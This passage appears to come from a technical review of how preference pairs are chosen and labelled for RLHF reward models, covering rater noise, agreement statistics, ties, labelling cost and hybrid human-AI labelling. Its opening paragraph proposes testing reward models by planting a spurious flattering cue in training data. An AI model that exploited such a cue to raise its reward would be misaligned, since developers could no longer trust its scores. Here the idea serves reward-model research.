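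Double Thompson sampling produced a less accurate reward model than random choice in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but its reward model might still be harder to exploit. Researchers could test this easily by planting a cue in the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* attaches a flattering phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. A reward model that scored answers only by whether they contained the phrase would rank 80% of those training pairs correctly, but only half of the pairs in a test set where the phrase is equally common on both sides. Researchers could start from a reward model with this fault, use each selection rule to choose new pairs, and count how many labels each rule needs before the phrase stops raising the score.

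## What changes when the rater is a person?

Most experiments on choosing pairs use simulated raters. A simulated rater either always picks the answer it scores higher or makes mistakes at exactly the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Unlike a person, it never tires, and it needs no more effort to label two nearly equal answers than an obvious pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that in most work on reward models, researchers assume that human labels follow the preference model, often without realising it.

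Simulated noise can also be weaker than its description suggests. *ABC-Align* (2026) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each reward gap and describes about 30% of its pairs as ambiguous. But the gaps themselves have a standard deviation of about 6, so the noise reverses only about 2.5% of the labels, and people disagree far more often than that.

All this flatters rules that look for close or uncertain pairs. The table lists the kinds of result most in doubt.

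| Result with simulated raters | What it assumes | What people might change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rules need far fewer labels than random choice | Every label costs the same | The selected pairs may take longer to judge |
| Rules that pick close pairs, such as double Thompson sampling, do well | Errors near a tie follow the Bradley-Terry formula | Raters who can't tell the answers apart may guess or follow a habit |
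| Enough labels will settle which answer is better | All raters share the same scores | Raters with different values will go on disagreeing |

Results in favour of large quality gaps are safer, since people make fewer mistakes on such pairs.

### How often people agree

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 58.6% of the 29 pairs where their first preference was slight, and in 73.9% of the 46 where it was strong. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too inconsistent for testing models and used only the strong ones.

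The Bradley-Terry model would produce the same repeat rates if the reward gaps were about 0.9 and 1.7, where the better answer wins 71% and 85% of the time. These rates therefore don't show that people depart from the model. Researchers would need to know the true gap to show that raters guess more often than the model predicts.

Different people also agree more often when the answers differ more in quality. Experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) agreed much more often about three systems of clearly different quality than about six systems that included several similar ones. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two people judged 350 pairs of images and agreed on 70.6%. They tended to declare ties on pairs that AI judges also scored similarly.

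Published datasets can make raters look more consistent than they are. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five labels for each of about 40,000 pairs, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three labels that agreed best and dropped any pair on which those three differed by more than 2. The remaining data has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated the same statistic for two datasets without removing disagreements and got 0.27 and 0.39.

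The filter also explains a result in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which tested whether raters' strength of preference in this dataset predicts another rater's choice. When the other raters agreed on a weak preference, the remaining rater chose the same answer 96% of the time. When their preference was stronger, the figure was 100%. A stronger preference means that at least one label was 2 or 3, so even an opposing label of −1 would be at least 3 steps away, and the filter had already removed every pair with labels that far apart.

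### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Zhang and colleagues looked at why raters disagree. Raters disagreed on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and on 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, which is hard to explain as guessing.

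The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand and attributed over 75% to personal taste or unclear prompts. A single disagreement could have several causes. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual errors and similar faults played a part in 14% and 24%. In one example involving length, the prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers have 356 and 53 words. People could reasonably prefer either one.

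*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which it calls noise, from disagreement caused by raters' beliefs and experiences, which it calls signal. Better instructions can reduce the noise, but the signal remains as aleatoric uncertainty. If a pair divides raters evenly, the Bradley-Terry model treats it as a tie, even if every rater has a strong preference.

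If raters disagree on 39% of the pairs in a candidate pool, as in MultiPref, and the budget covers 10% of the pool, entropy sampling could spend the whole budget on pairs that people can't settle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used human labels, did nearly the opposite by prioritizing objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarding those its raters couldn't decide. It did this because many pairs in its pool had extremely ambiguous preferences.

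Majority voting removes disagreement between raters from the reward model's training labels. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels gave one answer a clear advantage even on pairs that raters disagreed on. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, the model gave the higher-scoring answer a 66% chance of winning on average. Training on every individual label lowered this to 58%.

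### Time, position and length

Careful comparisons take minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), specialists spent 242 hours on about 3,000 evaluations, or nearly five minutes each. Half were comparisons and half were scores against a rubric. The researchers estimated the value of the specialists' time at about $16 per evaluation.

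None of these figures shows how judging time depends on the reward gap. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides a hint from a language-model judge. On one benchmark, the judge took 16% to 70% longer on the pairs a reward model was most uncertain about than on the same number of random pairs.

The order of the answers seems to matter little on average. In the HelpSteer3 data, the mean preference is −0.003, so raters as a group favoured neither the first answer nor the second. Individual raters may still favour one position. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, option A's share of wins ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across raters, although A may also have been better more often. If the answers are shown in random order, favouring one position has the same effect as occasionally answering at random.

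Random order doesn't correct for a bias toward longer answers. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that raters as a group tend to favour longer answers, even though individuals disagree about how long an answer should be. If raters choose by length when they can't otherwise tell two answers apart, a batch of close pairs will teach the reward model to prefer longer answers.

### Information per label and per minute

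Suppose a rater answers at random 30% of the time on close pairs and 5% of the time on clear ones. If ε is the share of random answers, the chance that the label favours A becomes

P = ε/2 + (1 − ε)p

and the total information from one label becomes

squared distance × (1 − ε)² [p(1 − p)]² / [P(1 − P)]

The table compares three pairs with the same squared distance, 8, as in the earlier trade-off between accuracy and friendliness. The times are assumptions.

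| Reward gap | Random answers | Information per label, ideal rater | Information per label, with random answers | Minutes per label | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2.00 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 1.4 | 5% | 1.27 | 1.08 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

With an ideal rater, the tied pair is the most informative. When raters sometimes answer at random, the pair with a gap of 1.4 gives the most information per label, and when time is counted, the pair with a gap of 2 gives the most per second. The tied pair loses its lead per label once raters answer it at random more than 26% of the time. This doesn't justify choosing the most obvious pairs, because at a gap of 4 the information per label is only 0.06, and the rater would have to answer in about 10 seconds to match the best rate in the table.

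Random choices by raters also bias the reward model if its developers don't allow for them. When 30% of choices are random, a true gap of 0.4 produces the same win rate as a gap of 0.28 would with an ideal rater.

### Ties and graded answers

The simplest remedy is to let raters say that two answers are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues, whose work on robots' questions came up earlier, model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can notice:

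P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − gap))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + gap))

"About equal" takes the remaining probability. If δ is 1, people choose it 46% of the time when the gap is 0 and 10% of the time when the gap is 3. A tie is useful because it suggests that the gap is small. In this model, offering the option raises the information per label by 15% at a gap of 0 and by 58% at a gap of 1.4, if the developer knows δ. Bıyık and colleagues found that offering it also reduced wrong answers, though only with simulated users.

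In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people rated 18% of the pairs as ties. Developers often throw such labels away. Removing pairs whose labels averaged to a tie shrank the HelpSteer3 training set by about 6% and the HelpSteer2 preference data by 22%.

Raters can also overuse the tie option. Tie rates in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Offering "cannot tell" as a separate answer would help. If a rater can't choose between two answers because they know nothing about Welsh property law, that isn't evidence that the answers are equally good, and the developer can send the pair to someone else.

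Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer gives more detail, but people use the scale differently. Raters from one of the two companies that labelled HelpSteer3 mostly chose "better", while those from the other more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the second company's prompts were easier.

The gain from using the strength of human preferences in training seems modest. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, a version of DPO that requires a larger margin for stronger preferences beat ordinary DPO in 50.6% of comparisons with a 1-billion-parameter model and 54.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model. A reward model judged the results, and each method had one training run. The paper's best method won 61.5% and 65.3%, but it also adjusts for length and for differences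 between prompts.

Raters can give more detailed labels without taking much longer. In the study of text spans, marking the parts of each answer that a rater liked or disliked took only 9% longer than a plain choice. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45 seconds for a plain choice, 53 with a five-point scale and 38 when raters also recorded their uncertainty. But it had only five raters per method, so the differences may come from the raters rather than the methods.

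### Repeating labels

A reward model will usually learn more from one label on each of three different pairs than from three labels on the same pair, although a majority of three independent labels is more reliable than a single label. If each label is right 71% of the time, the majority is right about 80% of the time, and accuracy of 85% per label rises to 94% for the majority.

Repeats are more useful for measuring the raters. Asking the same person again measures that person's consistency, while asking someone else shows whether other people share the preference. A developer who repeats 500 of 10,000 labels can estimate how often repeated labels match the originals, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Comparing that rate for pairs with small and large predicted reward gaps would show whether close pairs are noisier than the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

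### Questions people find easy

Bıyık and colleagues tested with real people whether maximising information gain, their remedy for near-duplicates, worked. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each question.

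Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. Volume removal more often showed them options they couldn't tell apart. In the two simulated settings, the researchers also used the answers to each method's questions to generate a final motion, and participants significantly preferred the one learned from information gain. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), again compared the two methods with real users and found that information gain learned faster.

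The 2019 study didn't compare information gain with random choice using human raters. In its simulations, questions chosen by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Information gain also relies on the Bradley-Terry model to predict which pairs people will find easy, so it won't avoid a pair that confuses the rater if the model predicts that the pair will be easy.

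To account for effort, the researchers choose the question with the largest

information gain − cost

and prove that the robot should stop asking when even the best question has a negative value. The cost can depend on the question. One version they tested favours options that differ mainly in one feature, because people may find them easier to interpret. For language models, the cost could be the expected reading time.

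### Choosing the rater along with the pair

Raters differ in what they know, so the best pair may depend on who will label it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability β for each subject, such as law or mathematics. The rater prefers A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

and one label provides information

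β² p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The algorithm checks every combination of pair and rater and picks the one that most increases the determinant of the total information matrix, as in D-optimal design.

A more reliable rater provides more information about close pairs but can provide less about clear ones. At a gap of 0.5, a rater with β = 2 provides 3.3 times as much information as a less reliable rater with β = 1. At a gap of 3, the same rater provides less than a quarter as much, because the answer is almost certain in advance. Under the formula, close pairs therefore go to experts and clearer ones to less reliable raters. This assignment assumes that raters make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. A rater who sometimes guesses at random provides less information at every gap.

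Liu and colleagues report that choosing both the pair and the rater gives better reward estimates than choosing at random, or choosing only the pair or only the rater. They used simulations and existing datasets, so the algorithm didn't assign new pairs to people. One of the datasets, PRISM, records who gave each label, which let them estimate reliability from real people's choices.

In this model, a rater can seem unreliable because of unusual values as well as carelessness. If most raters like short answers, someone who consistently prefers long ones will look unreliable on pairs that differ in length. The algorithm may then ask that person less often, so the learned reward reflects the majority's preferences even more.

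Raters may also struggle to judge on someone else's behalf. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time on prompts tailored to a fictional user. Some said they couldn't assess technical preferences they didn't share or understand. The results come from only 35 and 24 overlapping judgements, but they suggest the best rater for a personal request may be the person who made it.

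### Dividing the labels between people and models

A developer can also let a model label most pairs and have people label the rest. *CoAct* tests this division on mathematics and science problems. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the most common final answer becomes the preferred one. If too few of the eight answers agree, the pair becomes a candidate for checking. The method also checks some high-agreement pairs whose problems are unlike those it has already verified. More than 80% of the high-agreement pairs chosen this way had the wrong label.

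No people took part in *CoAct*, because GPT-5 supplied the expert labels, 300 per round for four rounds, with access to the correct answers. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 34.6% with randomly chosen expert labels, 36.4% with only the expert labels that *CoAct* selected, and 43.6% with the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from labels the model produced itself and extra problems it wrote.

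By the paper's formula, if a random share e of machine labels is wrong, each label is worth (1 − 2e)² of a correct one. At an error rate of 20%, 1,000 machine labels are worth 360 correct ones. The formula doesn't cover consistent mistakes, such as always favouring the longer answer.

Xu, Lu and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty to decide which pairs need a better judge. They trained a reward model on about 6,800 human preferences, then sent its most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks.

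| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Xu and colleagues suggest sending uncertain pairs to people instead but didn't try it. Their result depends on the judge being more accurate than the reward model on the selected pairs. People may not be more accurate if those pairs are uncertain because they are hard for everyone. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the responses. An AI judge matched the most common human rating less often when the people disagreed.

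A model can also be wrong when people have a clear preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model wrote one answer to each question with access to personal memories and the other without. Even on pairs where users strongly preferred one answer, an AI judge that could see those memories agreed with the user only 59.6% of the time, while a small model trained on other users' choices agreed 72.8% of the time. Automatic judges also favoured the personalised answers much more often than users did. If the judges are confident in those choices, sending people only the uncertain pairs would miss the mistakes, so people should also check a random sample of the confident ones.
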